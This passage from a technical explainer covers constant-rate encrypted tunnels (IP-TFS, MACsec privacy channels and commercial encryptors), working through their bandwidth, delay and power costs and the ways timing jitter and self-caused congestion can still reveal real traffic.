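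BlockOffset is most useful when the network loses a packet. Suppose the second outer packet never arrives. South's gateway has to drop the 650 bytes it has of the second inner packet, and the 60-byte and 240-byte packets are lost completely. The third outer packet starts in the middle of the 3,000-byte packet. Without an offset, the gateway might read those bytes as the start of a new packet and misread what follows. With the offset, it skips the remaining 2,000 bytes of the 3,000-byte packet and resumes reading where that packet ends, in the fourth outer packet.

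Even so, losing one outer packet has destroyed four of the five inner packets. Losing the third outer packet instead would have destroyed only the 3,000-byte packet. To reduce these losses, Hopps lets a gateway with spare capacity pad out the current outer packet and start the next inner packet in a fresh one. This makes the gateway more complicated and delays some packets slightly, and he leaves the question of when it is worthwhile to future research. A receiver can also refuse split packets, and the sender must then fit each inner packet into a single outer one.

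All packets in an IP-TFS tunnel have the Next Header value 144, including dummies, which contain only padding. The tunnel doesn't use the older dummies, which have the value 59. The gateway must send the pieces of a split packet in consecutive outer packets, but it may put dummies between them. If a burst of work leaves the gateway no time to prepare the next piece, it can keep to the schedule by sending a dummy, then continue the split packet in the next slot.

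The outer headers have to look alike too. Many networks mark phone calls and other urgent traffic with a priority in the IP header. By default, an IP-TFS gateway shouldn't copy that mark to the outer packet. If it did, an observer could see when urgent packets were passing, even though the tunnel hid their sizes and timing.

### A tunnel at 100 gigabits per second

North's tunnel runs at 200 megabits per second. The same arithmetic gives the schedule for a much faster one. Let $B$ be the bandwidth in bits per second and $S$ the size of each outer packet in bytes. For 100 gigabits per second and 9,000-byte packets, a size that many private networks allow, the number of packets per second is

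$$r = \frac{B}{8S} = \frac{100 \times 10^9}{8 \times 9{,}000} \approx 1.39 \text{ million},$$

which is one every 0.72 microseconds. With 1,500-byte packets, the gateway would have to send 8.33 million per second, or one every 0.12 microseconds.

This tunnel would slightly exceed the capacity of a 100-gigabit Ethernet port. Ethernet adds 38 bytes to each packet for the header, checksum, preamble and gap between packets, so the port can send only about 1.383 million packets per second. The administrator would have to set the tunnel to 99.58 gigabits per second or less, or packets would queue at the port and fall behind schedule.

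High speed also uses up sequence numbers. ESP's original counter has 32 bits. If the receiver checks for replayed packets, as it does by default, Kent requires the two gateways to agree on new keys before the counter returns to zero. At 1.39 million packets per second, the counter runs out in 51.5 minutes. Dummies use up sequence numbers too, so an idle tunnel needs new keys as often as a busy one. To avoid changing keys so often, both ends can count with 64 bits and transmit only the lower 32. IKEv2, the protocol that IPsec gateways use to agree on keys, selects the 64-bit counter by default.

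The receiving gateway needs different settings too. Networks sometimes deliver packets out of order, and an IP-TFS receiver has to sort them before it can rejoin the split ones. If a packet is missing, the receiver waits for a set number of later packets to arrive, then treats it as lost. Hopps mentions three as a suggested default. Three packets take 180 microseconds to arrive on North's tunnel, but only 2.2 microseconds on the 100-gigabit tunnel. Light travels about 440 metres through fibre in that shorter time. If a carrier spread the packets over two routes whose lengths differed by more than this, South's gateway would discard many packets that arrived safely but late. The administrator can avoid this by setting the gateway to wait for more packets, but it would then use more memory and add more delay after a real loss.

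### Fixed rate or congestion control

IP-TFS has two modes. In the fixed-rate mode, the gateway sends at the chosen rate regardless of network conditions. Hopps permits this mode only where the user has full administrative control over every path the tunnel might take.

Most internet traffic slows down when packets go missing, but a fixed-rate tunnel doesn't. If North's tunnel crossed a crowded public link, it would keep using 200 megabits per second while everyone else's transfers slowed down, and at night it would use that capacity for dummies. North would also lose real packets when the link overflowed, because routers, like observers, can't tell them from dummies and would drop both.

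An organisation's own fibre clearly meets the condition. A leased circuit with reserved capacity serves the same purpose, since the tunnel can't crowd out other users' traffic, but it is less clear that a customer fully controls a path that a carrier operates. The IEEE 802.1 briefing on the corresponding work for Ethernet is less strict and includes a service provider's links among those that suit its constant-rate design.

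Even a private path can fail or be misconfigured, so Hopps wants gateways to report lost packets to the administrator and recommends a circuit breaker as a last resort. In the simplest version, the administrator sets a loss rate and a duration, perhaps 5% for 30 seconds. If losses stay above that rate for that long, the gateway shuts the tunnel down and raises an alarm, and someone has to investigate before traffic can resume. Until then, North and South have no connection. An administrator in a hurry might restore it with an ordinary tunnel, which would again expose packet sizes and the gaps between packets.

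The other mode is for networks that the user shares with others. The gateway lowers its rate when the network is congested and raises it again afterwards, so an observer can see the rate change, but the packets stay the same size. Each packet can have a longer header of 24 bytes, in which South's gateway reports how often packets go missing and both gateways exchange the timestamps they need to measure the round-trip time. South must report at least once per round trip. If North receives no reports for several round trips, it treats this as congestion and slows down.

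Hopps doesn't insist on a particular method for choosing the rate, but he recommends one that treats TCP traffic fairly. Its main formula is

$$X = \frac{1}{R\left(\sqrt{\frac{2p}{3}} + 12\sqrt{\frac{3p}{8}}\;p\,(1+32p^2)\right)},$$

where $X$ is the number of packets per second, $R$ is the round-trip time in seconds and $p$ is the rate of loss events. A loss event is one or more losses close together, so $p = 0.001$ means one event for every thousand packets. When losses are rare, only the first term matters, and

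$$p \approx \frac{1.5}{(RX)^2}.$$

Suppose the round trip between North and South takes 10 milliseconds. To keep up 16,667 packets per second, the tunnel can tolerate one loss event in about 18,500 packets, or roughly one per second. A 100-gigabit tunnel with 9,000-byte packets can tolerate only one in 129 million, or one every 93 seconds. If loss events are more frequent than this, the formula cuts the rate. A slow tunnel can therefore hold a steady rate across an ordinary shared network, but a very fast one needs a path with almost no loss, which in practice means reserved capacity. An organisation with such a path could probably use the fixed-rate mode anyway.

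The standard also allows a third way of sending, with no set rate. The gateway packs and splits inner packets as above, but sends only when it has data. Hopps makes no promises about what this hides, but mentions it because packing itself reduces overhead on small packets and avoids problems with large ones.

### Privacy frames and privacy channels on Ethernet

Many links between sites carry Ethernet frames encrypted with MACsec, rather than IP packets. For these links, the IEEE 802.1 Working Group's *802.1AEdk* (2023) adds a stage called MAC Privacy protection before encryption. The ISO adopted the same text as an international standard the following year, as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Telecommunications and exchange between information technology systems* (2024).

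In an early version of *Draft Standard for Local and Metropolitan Area Networks* (Seaman, 2020), the sending device puts the user's whole frame, including its addresses, inside an outer frame. MACsec then encrypts everything except the outer frame's addresses, which belong to the two protecting devices. Each piece inside has a label giving its type and, where needed, its length, so an outer frame can hold any mixture of whole frames, fragments and padding.

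The sender can then choose how much to hide. Ethernet traffic has eight priority levels, and the administrator assigns each level to one of the following treatments.

| Treatment | When the device sends it | What an observer still sees |
|---|---|---|
| None (MACsec alone) | at once | the user's addresses, and the size and time of each frame |
| Privacy frame | at once | the time and approximate size of each frame |
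| Privacy channel | on a fixed schedule, in frames of one size | the channel's rate and frame size |

A privacy frame holds one user frame. By default, the device rounds the privacy frame's length up in steps of 64 bytes, which hides small differences in size, but an observer can still tell a 200-byte packet from a 1,400-byte one. Seaman says that an administrator who chooses privacy frames has decided that this remaining leak is unimportant, and gives messages between routers as an example.

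A privacy channel is the Ethernet equivalent of a fixed-rate IP-TFS tunnel, and packs, splits and pads user frames in much the same way. If a user frame arrives while the device is sending an outer frame that consists of padding, Seaman also lets the device put the user frame into the unsent part, which reduces the wait.

A link can have two channels, one for urgent traffic and one for the rest. The device counts fragments separately for each channel, so it can send an urgent frame partway through sending a large one.

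IP-TFS gateways negotiate the format before they start. The main difference on Ethernet is that every device that follows the standard must be able to unpack any valid outer frame, and it also accepts ordinary frames. An organisation can therefore install the devices at both ends, check that they work, and turn on the protection later, one direction at a time.

Fedyk (2021) calculated the timing in *MACsec Privacy Rate Specification*, a set of working slides for the project. A full-sized user frame of 1,518 bytes takes up 1,596 bytes on the wire, including the privacy and MACsec fields, the preamble and the gap between frames. A channel that fills a 10-gigabit link sends one such frame every 1,277 nanoseconds. On a 100-gigabit link, the exact interval is 127.68 nanoseconds. Hardware that counts in whole nanoseconds has to use 128, so the channel runs at 99.75 gigabits per second. These settings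 count the preamble and gap as part of the bandwidth, so a 100-gigabit channel fits a 100-gigabit port, unlike the IP-TFS tunnel above.

The device can depart slightly from the schedule when higher-priority frames go first and delay the channel. It may then send several outer frames close together to catch up. Seaman argues that this reveals nothing unless the frames that cause the delay are related to the traffic in the channel.

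The weaker treatment is the default. IEEE 802.1 Working Group's *ieee802-dot1ae-pry* (2022), a machine-readable description of the settings, leaves both channels off until an administrator enables them. If an administrator assigns traffic to a channel but enables neither, the device sends that traffic as privacy frames instead, and the link keeps working. The link would seem protected, but an observer could still see every burst and pause.

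### What gateways and encryptors support

Linux has supported the new packet format for constant-rate IPsec tunnels since version 6.14, released in March 2025. Administrators usually set up these tunnels with separate software that negotiates the keys, while the kernel handles the packets. A popular choice is strongSwan, which is free and has supported the format since version 6.0.2. Its option for the format is called `iptfs`.

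The name is misleading because, according to strongSwan's *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, the kernel only packs and splits packets so far. It doesn't send at a constant rate or pad small packets. Hopps (2024) calls the feature "demand driven (i.e., non-constant send rate)" in a patch submitted to the kernel's developers. In the text that went into the kernel with the code, he lists its benefits as better use of bandwidth and fewer problems with packet size.

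If North and South switched on this option, the traffic an observer sees would barely change. By default, the gateway doesn't wait for more packets, so each packet of the phone call would leave in its own small outer packet, 50 times a second. The backup would fill its outer packets more completely, but it would still come in a burst every 15 minutes. Packing can hide a little more if the administrator configures the gateway to wait. In one of strongSwan's tests, a computer sends four short test messages in quick succession, and the gateway combines them into one outer packet. An observer would see one larger packet instead of four small ones when the computer sent them.

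The option may even reduce protection, because administrators can't combine it with the older TFC padding, which strongSwan also supports. A site that now pads its packets to a fixed length would expose their sizes again if it switched to `iptfs`. If the gateway at the other end doesn't support the new format, strongSwan silently sets up an ordinary tunnel. Hopps requires a gateway to delete such a tunnel if it is unacceptable, but strongSwan has no setting to require the new format.

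The Linux code is also still new. OSV's *CVE-2026-31472* (2026) describes a flaw that came directly from the format, in which the receiver uses the length of each inner packet to find the next one. If a packet's stated length was zero, the kernel stayed on that packet in an endless loop. The developers fixed this by checking the length first. Kernel developers were still correcting errors in this part of the code in November 2026, including a failure to release memory after a faulty packet.

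The constant-rate mode in Senetas's *Traffic Flow Security* runs at 10 megabits to 10 gigabits per second on dedicated hardware, the company's CN4000 and CN6000 encryptors. It uses the same basic method as IP-TFS and privacy channels, but in Senetas's own format, so both ends need the company's equipment. Every outer frame has an identical header of 12 to 82 bytes, which the administrator writes by hand and which can include the labels a carrier's network needs. The encryptor fills unused space with random data before encrypting it.

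The mode is optional, and it requires the carrier's network to deliver frames in the order they were sent. Some carriers also need to exchange unencrypted control messages with the customer's equipment. Senetas lets these bypass the constant-rate stream, but only if the administrator allows it for each type of message. Senetas' *CN Series Encryptors FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024), which the company wrote for a US government security certificate, still includes the mode under the name TRANSEC. The certificate also covers two 100-gigabit models in the CN9000 series, but the technical paper mentions the constant-rate mode only for the slower series.

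There is little public evidence of products that implement the IEEE's version. The IEEE 802.1 Working Group's *802.1AE* lists it as a current part of MACsec, and a revision of the whole standard is under way. Fedyk edited the IEEE's version, and its privacy channels closely resemble his earlier E-TFS format, so a Viasat KG-142 with the E-TFS upgrade may already do something similar.

This leaves ordinary buyers with a wide gap between the standards and the available equipment. The arithmetic for a 100-gigabit-per-second constant-rate tunnel is simple, but the fastest commercial mode with published details runs at 10 gigabits per second. An organisation could reach 100 by running ten pairs of these encryptors in parallel, each sending its own constant stream. It would have to divide the real traffic among them before encryption and keep all ten sending at the same rate, however little traffic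 there was.

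## What do padding and constant rate cost in bandwidth and delay?

In addition to the user's data, a constant-rate link uses bandwidth for headers on every outer packet, padding in partly full packets, and dummy packets when there is nothing to send. *MACsec Privacy Frame Stats* (Fedyk, 2021) gives an example of an Ethernet privacy channel in which a device receives 250 outer frames of 1,572 bytes each.

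| What the frames contain | Bytes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User data | 170,516 | 43.4% |
| Outer headers, 52 bytes per frame | 13,000 | 3.3% |
| Padding in the 143 frames that carry data | 46,844 | 11.9% |
| Padding in the 107 dummy frames | 162,640 | 41.4% |

Better packing can reduce the padding in frames that carry data, and larger frames can reduce the share of bandwidth that headers take. Neither reduces dummy traffic, because it fills the time when the user has nothing to send. The only way to send less of it is to lower the link's rate, which makes real data wait longer.

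### Headers and padding

Hopps compares IP-TFS with ESP's older padding method for a tunnel that uses 256-bit AES. Headers and other fields take up 58 bytes of a 1,500-byte IP-TFS outer packet, which leaves 1,442 bytes for user data. The overhead is 58/1,442, or 4.02%, whatever the size of the inner packets, because IP-TFS packs them together. Under the older method, a 40-byte acknowledgement gets its own outer packet and needs 1,406 bytes of padding, which is 3,515% of its size.

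The next table uses Hopps's figures for a 10-gigabit Ethernet link. It shows how much of the link's capacity can carry inner packets when data is always waiting and outer packets are 1,500 bytes long.

| Inner packet | Older padding | IP-TFS | Ordinary ESP, no padding | Plain Ethernet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bytes | 2.60% | 93.76% | 35.09% | 47.62% |
| 256 bytes | 16.64% | 93.76% | 77.58% | 87.07% |
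| 576 bytes | 37.45% | 93.76% | 88.62% | 93.81% |
| 1,442 bytes | 93.76% | 93.76% | 95.12% | 97.43% |
| 1,500 bytes | 48.76% | 93.76% | 95.30% | 97.53% |

With small packets, IP-TFS carries more data than unprotected Ethernet. Plain Ethernet adds 38 bytes of headers and gaps to every packet, while IP-TFS fits 36 acknowledgements into one outer packet and adds its headers only once.

The older method does as well as IP-TFS when the inner packets are large, all the same size and just small enough to fit. A 1,442-byte packet needs only 4 bytes of padding. Hopps lists this as an overhead of 0.3%, against 4.02% for IP-TFS, but for packets that fit, his figures for the older method include only the padding and leave out the 54 bytes of headers. With the headers included, both methods add 58 bytes.

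A full-sized 1,500-byte packet doesn't fit, so the older method splits it in two and pads the second part, which halves the usable capacity. An administrator can avoid this by configuring the computers at each site to send slightly smaller packets. A site that mostly moves large files could therefore use the older method with little extra bandwidth, but a site with many phone calls and acknowledgements couldn't.

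Packing also adds a small delay, because each inner packet shares its outer packet with other data that takes time to send. On the 10-gigabit link, Hopps calculates a delay of 1.17 microseconds for a 40-byte packet in a 1,500-byte outer packet, and 7.17 microseconds in a 9,000-byte one. The older method adds almost the same delay, since padding takes as long to send as data. Light travels about 1.4 kilometres through fibre in seven microseconds, so this delay hardly matters between distant sites. The larger outer packets also raise the usable capacity to 98.94%.

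All these figures leave out the dummy packets that an idle tunnel sends. In the North and South example, the tunnel can carry 2.16 terabytes a day from North to South, but 96 backups of about 136 megabytes each total only 13 gigabytes. Dummy packets and padding take up more than 99% of the tunnel's capacity.

### Choosing the rate

Let $C$ be the rate at which the tunnel can carry user data, after headers, and let $m$ be the average rate of real traffic. The utilisation is

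$$u = \frac{m}{C},$$

and the remaining share, $1 - m/C$, is cover traffic. For each bit of real data, the link sends $C/m - 1$ bits of cover.

Suppose an office link carries 50 megabits per second on average and 1 gigabit per second at its busiest. If the administrator sets the tunnel to a constant rate equal to the peak, it carries 10.8 terabytes a day in each direction, of which only 0.54 terabytes, or 5%, is real traffic.

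A lower rate saves bandwidth but delays bursts. A burst of $B$ bits needs $B/C$ seconds to get through. If the sending computer could have sent it at a rate of $P$, the extra delay for the last bit is

$$\frac{B}{C} - \frac{B}{P}.$$

Someone in the office copies a 1.25-gigabyte file, which takes 10 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. The times assume that nothing else is using the tunnel.

| Tunnel rate | Utilisation | Cover per bit of real data | Time to copy the file |
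|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 5% | 19 bits | 10 seconds |
| 500 Mb/s | 10% | 9 bits | 20 seconds |
| 200 Mb/s | 25% | 3 bits | 50 seconds |
| 100 Mb/s | 50% | 1 bit | 100 seconds |

*TARANET* suggests setting the rate from past traffic, as the average plus a chosen number of standard deviations. This suits a link whose traffic stays close to its average. In the most uneven case, the office link would run at 1 gigabit per second for 5% of the time and carry nothing for the rest. The standard deviation would then be 218 megabits per second, and a rate two standard deviations above the average would be 486 megabits per second. At that rate, 90% of the tunnel's traffic would be cover traffic, and bursts would still take twice as long to send as before.

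A constant-rate link adds no delay only if it sends packets at least as often as the real traffic does at its fastest. *Traffic Confirmation Attacks Despite Noise* (2016) expresses this in terms of the smallest gap between real packets, and points out that it takes a lot of bandwidth for web browsing, which comes in short bursts.

The acceptable delay depends on the traffic. A nightly backup can wait several minutes, but Liu and colleagues put the limit for a phone call at 150 milliseconds one way. On the 100-megabit tunnel, 1.9 megabytes of file data queued ahead of the call would use up that limit. The gateway can prevent this by moving call packets to the front of the queue, which an observer can't see. The gateway is unlikely to have enough memory for a whole file, so it discards packets when its queue is full. TCP then slows the sending computer to the tunnel's rate, and most of the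 file waits on that computer.

The same formula applies to much larger transfers. A 10-gigabyte burst is 80 gigabits, so it takes 0.8 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. If one occurs every 10 seconds, the average is 8 gigabits per second and utilisation is 8%. A tunnel running at 20 gigabits per second would raise utilisation to 40%, but each burst would take 4 seconds. The extra time doesn't matter if the data only has to arrive before the next burst. If other work has to wait for the transfer, each burst delays it by an extra 3.2 seconds.

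The two directions can also run at different rates. North's backup needs a fast tunnel to South, but the acknowledgements coming back need only about 2 megabits per second. Liu and colleagues estimate that two-way cover doubles the overhead, but this applies when both directions run at the same rate. An observer can tell from unequal rates which site expects to send more, but not when it sends.

### Random arrivals and bursts

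Queueing theory offers a simple estimate of delay for a link whose packets arrive independently and at random. If each real packet fills one outer packet and the gateway sends an outer packet every $T$ seconds, the average wait before a packet leaves is

$$W = \frac{T}{2(1-u)}.$$

On a link that sends one packet every 60 microseconds, as North's tunnel does, the average wait is 40 microseconds at 25% utilisation, 150 at 80% and 600 at 95%. These figures are a reasonable guide when the traffic comes from thousands of people doing unrelated things, because their busy moments rarely coincide. A constant-rate link carrying such traffic could probably run almost full with very little delay.

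On the office link at 200 megabits per second, the last packet of the file waits 40 seconds if the computer sends at full speed and the gateway can store the file. The formula again predicts 40 microseconds, a millionth of that, because utilisation is also 25%. The packets of a file copy arrive together rather than independently, and during those 10 seconds the load is five times what the tunnel can carry. The formula uses the average load over the day, which doesn't show such bursts. An administrator planning for them needs to know how large they are and how long their packets can wait.

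### A 100-gigabit link kept full

In *ditto*, Meier, Lenders and Vanbever (2022) measured the added bandwidth and delay on real equipment. They programmed two commercial switches to keep a 100-gigabit link between them full at all times. The switches can add padding and dummy packets but can't split packets, so the system uses a repeating pattern of packet sizes instead of a single size. The pattern never changes with the traffic, so it hides activity as well as a single size would.

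Suppose a quarter of the real packets are 500 bytes long, a quarter are 1,000 and half are 1,500. Padding them all to 1,500 adds 375 bytes to the average packet, or a third of its size. A repeating pattern of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500 bytes needs no padding. However, a packet may have to wait for a slot of the right size, and if no other packet fits the slots before it, the switch fills them with dummies.

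The link lost almost no real traffic up to 90 gigabits per second when all packets were the same size, but the limit fell to about 70 for an even spread of sizes and 60 for recorded internet traffic. Meier and colleagues also ran file transfers, phone calls and web browsing over the link, and saw no significant effect on them until the total load reached 70 to 80 gigabits per second, depending on the mix of packet sizes. They attribute the limits partly to the switches, which control their sending rates only on average and have to pass a packet through several times to add much padding.

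In a simulation of better hardware, one megabyte of memory was enough for recorded internet traffic at up to 90% load, though delays began to rise steeply around that point. The simulation accepts at most one packet for each packet it sends, so it tests how well packets fit the pattern, but not what happens when data arrives faster than the link can carry it.

The system also uses extra switch capacity. Each real packet goes through the switch twice. With patterns of three or six sizes, every protected port needs two more ports to feed packets back in, so a 64-port switch can protect about 20 links. But the operator rarely has to recalculate the pattern. One pattern worked for ten months of internet traffic with hardly any increase in padding.

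### Ten sites instead of two

The cost of cover grows quickly when an organisation connects every site directly to every other. With $n$ sites, the number of links is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

so ten sites need 45 links and twenty need 190. If each of the 45 links runs at 1 gigabit per second in both directions, the network carries 90 gigabits per second at all hours. Each site needs 9 gigabits per second of capacity each way. If it still sends only 50 megabits per second on average, utilisation falls to 0.56%.

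If a site divided a 1-gigabit line equally among its nine tunnels, a file that takes 10 seconds to copy at the line's full rate would take 90 seconds.

Connecting all the sites through one central site reduces the number of links to nine. Traffic between any two other sites then crosses two links and waits in two queues. The central site must also decrypt everything it passes on, which exposes the whole organisation's traffic pattern inside one gateway.

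### Shared paths and dedicated fibre

On a shared network, the organisation may pay for cover traffic as if it were real data. If the carrier charged one cent per gigabyte, the office tunnel, running at 1 gigabit per second, would cost $108 a day in each direction, of which $5.40 would pay for real data.

Dummies can delay the traffic they protect as well as crowd out other users. Lantern, an online collection of research summaries, reports a simulation from *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses* (2026). The defences it tested add dummies, without holding back real packets, to hide which websites people visit. They caused no delay on an unrestricted path, but 43.9% more delay when the path could carry only a limited number of packets per second.

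Dedicated fibre or a leased circuit costs the same whether busy or idle, and most of this capacity is idle. *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way* (Odlyzko, 2003) estimated that organisations used 3 to 5% of their private lines' capacity, compared with 10 to 15% for internet backbones and over 30% for the telephone network. Odlyzko attributed the difference to patterns of use, fast growth and capacity that comes in large steps. More recently, *A Sleep Study for ISP Networks* (Röllin, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) found an average load of 2.1% on the links of the Swiss national research network and 1.2% on those of the Dutch one.

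At 4% utilisation, filling a private line takes 24 bits of cover traffic for each bit of real data, but the bill for the line doesn't change. The organisation can still use the spare capacity for its own traffic, since real data replaces dummy traffic. If another link fails, the gateway can also replace dummy traffic with the diverted traffic.

But the organisation can no longer share that capacity or use it for traffic outside the tunnel. This matters most to companies that already fill their links. According to Meier and colleagues, most private networks between sites run well below 60% of capacity, but Google and Microsoft get close to 100% by using spare room for background transfers. More than half of that traffic can be delayed. Such a company could also send its background transfers through the tunnel, where they would replace dummy packets and reduce the bandwidth used only for cover.

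### Power

Sending dummies uses little extra electricity, because network equipment draws most of its power even when idle. El-Zahr and Zilberman, in *From Measurement to Emissions*, measured three switches, each with 32 ports of 100 gigabits per second. The switches drew between 134 and 236 watts when idle and between 180 and 328 watts at their maximum. Spread over the ports in use, the difference is less than 3 watts per port, or about 26 kilowatt-hours a year for a port that is always full. The switches weren't encrypting traffic, so this figure excludes the power a gateway needs to encrypt dummies.

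Large outer packets also reduce power use. At 20% load, one of the switches drew 33 watts more with 64-byte packets than with 1,500-byte packets, although the other two drew only 2 to 4 watts more.

*It Is Time to Address Network Power Proportionality* (Röllin, Jacob and Vanbever, 2025) cites estimates that only 5 to 20% of network equipment's maximum power depends on load. *The Internet is Getting Emptier; That's a Sustainability Problem* (Jacob, 2024) gives a lower figure for a whole network, calculating that carrying all the traffic on the Swiss research network takes about 6 watts, or 0.02% of the network's power. If power rises in proportion to traffic, filling every link would take about 300 watts, or 1%.

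A constant-rate link can't be switched off to save power, because it has to send dummies all day. In 2024 simulations by Röllin and colleagues, the Swiss and Dutch networks could turn off more than a third of their links without causing congestion. For now, the lost saving is small. Jacob puts the actual saving from turning off links at less than 1%, because current equipment keeps drawing power for ports that are supposedly off.

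He is more concerned about the long-term effect of extra traffic. Operators build networks for the busiest hour, so more traffic at that hour leads them to install more equipment, which then draws power all day. Constant-rate cover traffic is always present at the busiest hour. On a shared network, the extra equipment it requires could therefore use far more electricity than sending the dummy packets does.

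## How can real traffic show through a constant-rate stream?

Real equipment never keeps exactly to a constant-rate schedule. Packets leave slightly late, networks drop some of them, and administrators change the rate or restart the link. These irregularities help an observer only if they depend on the real traffic, for example if a busy office disturbs the stream more than a quiet one does.

### A busy gateway runs slightly late

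A gateway built from an ordinary computer sends packets on a timer. But every real packet that arrives from the office interrupts the processor. If one arrives just as the timer goes off, the outgoing packet leaves a few microseconds late, and this happens more often when the office is busy.

Fu, Graham and colleagues (2003), in *On Effectiveness of Link Padding for Statistical Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested whether an observer could exploit these delays. They used two computers running real-time Linux as gateways and sent a fixed-size packet every 10 milliseconds. Real packets reached the sending gateway at random times, averaging either 10 or 40 per second. The observer first studied the gaps between packets at both rates on a copy of the system, then recorded the gaps on the link itself and had to identify the rate. Guessing would be right half the time.

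The average gap between packets did not reveal the real rate. If a packet leaves 5 microseconds late, the gap before it grows to 10.005 milliseconds and the gap after it shrinks to 9.995, so the average stays at 10. But late packets make the gaps vary more. Fu and colleagues measured this variation using the variance and the entropy, which they calculated by sorting the gaps into narrow bins and measuring how widely they were spread among them. With enough packets, they could identify the real rate 100% of the time using either measure. Entropy worked better because a few very long delays can distort the variance.

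In a follow-up, Fu, Graham and colleagues (2003), in *Analytical and Empirical Analysis of Countermeasures to Traffic Analysis Attacks*, found that 1,000 packets, or ten seconds of recording, were enough for almost perfect detection. They also derived a formula for the observer's chance of being right. Let $r$ be the variance of the gaps at the higher real rate divided by the variance at the lower one. With $n$ packets, the detection rate is about

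$$v \approx 1 - \frac{C}{n-1},$$

or 50% if that is higher, where $C$ depends only on $r$. When $r$ is only slightly above 1, $C$ is close to $4/(r-1)^2$, so 99% detection takes about $400/(r-1)^2$ packets. If the busier traffic raises the variance by 1%, the observer needs 4 million packets. That takes 11 hours at 100 packets per second, but four minutes on North's 200-megabit tunnel and three seconds on the 100-gigabit tunnel described earlier. Fast links therefore make small timing errors much easier to detect.

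Other traffic along the path adds timing noise, which makes detection harder. Fu and colleagues placed the observer behind a router whose outgoing link was 40% full, and the detection rate from 1,000 packets fell to about 70%. Across a university campus, the rate stayed high for most of a day. Between Ohio and Texas, with more than 15 routers on the path, it still exceeded 65% at quiet times such as 2 a.m. But noise mostly slows the observer down. By the same formula, an observer who is right 70% of the time after 1,000 packets would reach 99% after about 30,000, or five minutes, if the real traffic rate didn't change.

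*Using covert channels to evaluate the effectiveness of flow confidentiality measures* (Graham, Zhu and colleagues, 2005) treats such imperfections as a covert channel, an unintended path by which information escapes, and measures its capacity. In those terms, an observer who can tell two equally likely rates apart 70% of the time learns at least 0.12 bits from each recording.

### Random gaps and better clocks

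As a remedy, Fu and colleagues proposed varying the timer at random. They drew each interval from a normal distribution with an average of 10 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 2, limited to between 1 and 19 milliseconds. Detection fell to about 50% for all three statistics, because the deliberate variation is so much larger than the gateway's own delays that $r$ is almost exactly 1. They calculated that even with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, 99% detection would take more than $10^{11}$ packets, or over 30 years of recording.

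Sending at random intervals uses the same bandwidth and raises the average wait for the next slot only from 5 milliseconds to 5.2. The intervals must be unpredictable, because an observer who could reproduce them could subtract them from the observed timings and study what was left.

Randomizing the gaps between packets works less well on faster links, because the gaps are shorter and leave less room for variation. North's tunnel sends a packet every 60 microseconds, so the same proportion of randomness gives a standard deviation of only 12 microseconds. Suppose that busy traffic adds 1 square microsecond to the variance of the gaps, as a random delay of about a microsecond would. By the formula, an observer would then need 8.3 million packets, or about eight minutes of traffic, for 99% detection. On the slow link that Fu and colleagues tested, the same disturbance would take millions of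 years to detect.

Load can still delay sending on more recent servers. In *Pacer*, Mehta, Alzayat and colleagues built a system to hide the traffic of customers who share a cloud server. They measured how late it was in telling the network card to send about 550 million batches of packets over 24 hours. The longest delay was 44 microseconds when the server had no other work and 65 when it was heavily loaded. This is not a replication, because they measured the delays inside the server and didn't try to infer the load from packets on the wire.

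Their remedy is to prepare packets early, so that the processor only has to check its clock until they are due. In a repeat of the test, preparing packets 35 microseconds early hid every delay. Doing this for each packet separately would limit a processor core to about 28,600 packets per second, or 343 megabits per second with 1,500-byte packets. The system therefore sends a batch of packets every 120 microseconds and reaches about 7.6 gigabits per second.

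A few delays may still exceed the margin. In earlier runs, fewer than 20 batches in 550 million exceeded it, by up to 5 microseconds. The system widens the margin whenever this happens, so an observer has few chances to see it again. Mehta and colleagues also couldn't rule out that other work on the server delayed the final instruction to the network card, although they found no clear sign of this. They suggest using a card that accepts packets in advance and sends each at a stated time.

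Dedicated hardware is the more thorough solution, because the office's packets can't interrupt the device that keeps time. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) also uses a programmable network device to prevent leaks. But hardware timing doesn't always work with random gaps. The network cards tested for *MoonGen* (2014), a program that generates test traffic, could pace packets only at a constant rate on their own. To produce other patterns, the program fills the gaps between real test packets with invalid packets of the right length, which the next device discards. The port never stops sending, so the timing depends on the lengths of the invalid packets rather than on a software timer.

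A constant-rate tunnel that keeps its port constantly busy has a similar advantage, because each packet leaves as soon as the one before it has gone and there is no timer to disturb. The gateway only has to supply packets fast enough. If it falls behind while packing and encrypting a lot of real data, the port briefly runs empty and the observer sees a gap. The gateway can fill such gaps with dummy packets prepared in advance.

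### Congestion that the office causes itself

A congestion-controlled IP-TFS tunnel slows down when packets go missing, which is safe only if the real traffic has no effect on the losses. The tunnel puts the same load on the network whether it is carrying data or dummies, but the office may send related traffic outside the tunnel, and that could affect the losses.

Suppose North's backup program sends one copy to South through the tunnel and another to a cloud storage company over the ordinary internet. Both copies leave the building on the same line.

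1. Between backups, the tunnel has about one loss event per 20,000 packets. With a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the standard's recommended formula allows it to run at its full 200 megabits per second.
2. At nine o'clock, the cloud copy fills the line and the router starts dropping packets. The tunnel now has one loss event per 2,000 packets.
3. Within a few seconds, the formula cuts the tunnel's rate to about 5,450 packets per second, or 65 megabits.
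4. The cloud copy finishes, and the tunnel speeds up again.

An observer near South never sees the cloud copy, but sees the tunnel slow down every 15 minutes. The slowdowns reveal the backup schedule again, even though every packet in the tunnel is the same size.

An overloaded receiver could have the same effect. South's gateway has to reassemble and forward real packets, but can discard dummies immediately. If it drops outer packets when it is busy, it reports them as lost and North slows down.

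Mehta and colleagues' system pauses its schedule when the network is congested. They argue that this is safe because network conditions depend only on disguised traffic and other people's traffic. The argument holds for strangers' traffic but not for the cloud copy, which comes from the same office and starts at the same time as the backup.

Switching to the fixed-rate mode alone doesn't solve this. North would keep sending 16,667 packets per second, but the router would still drop some of them whenever the cloud copy ran. ESP doesn't encrypt its packet numbers, so an observer near South could count the missing packets and find the same 15-minute pattern. To avoid this, North could reserve part of the line for the tunnel or send the cloud copy through its own constant-rate tunnel. Even with reserved bandwidth, a shared router queue could delay the tunnel's packets slightly whenever the cloud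 copy ran.

### Markings on the outside of the packet

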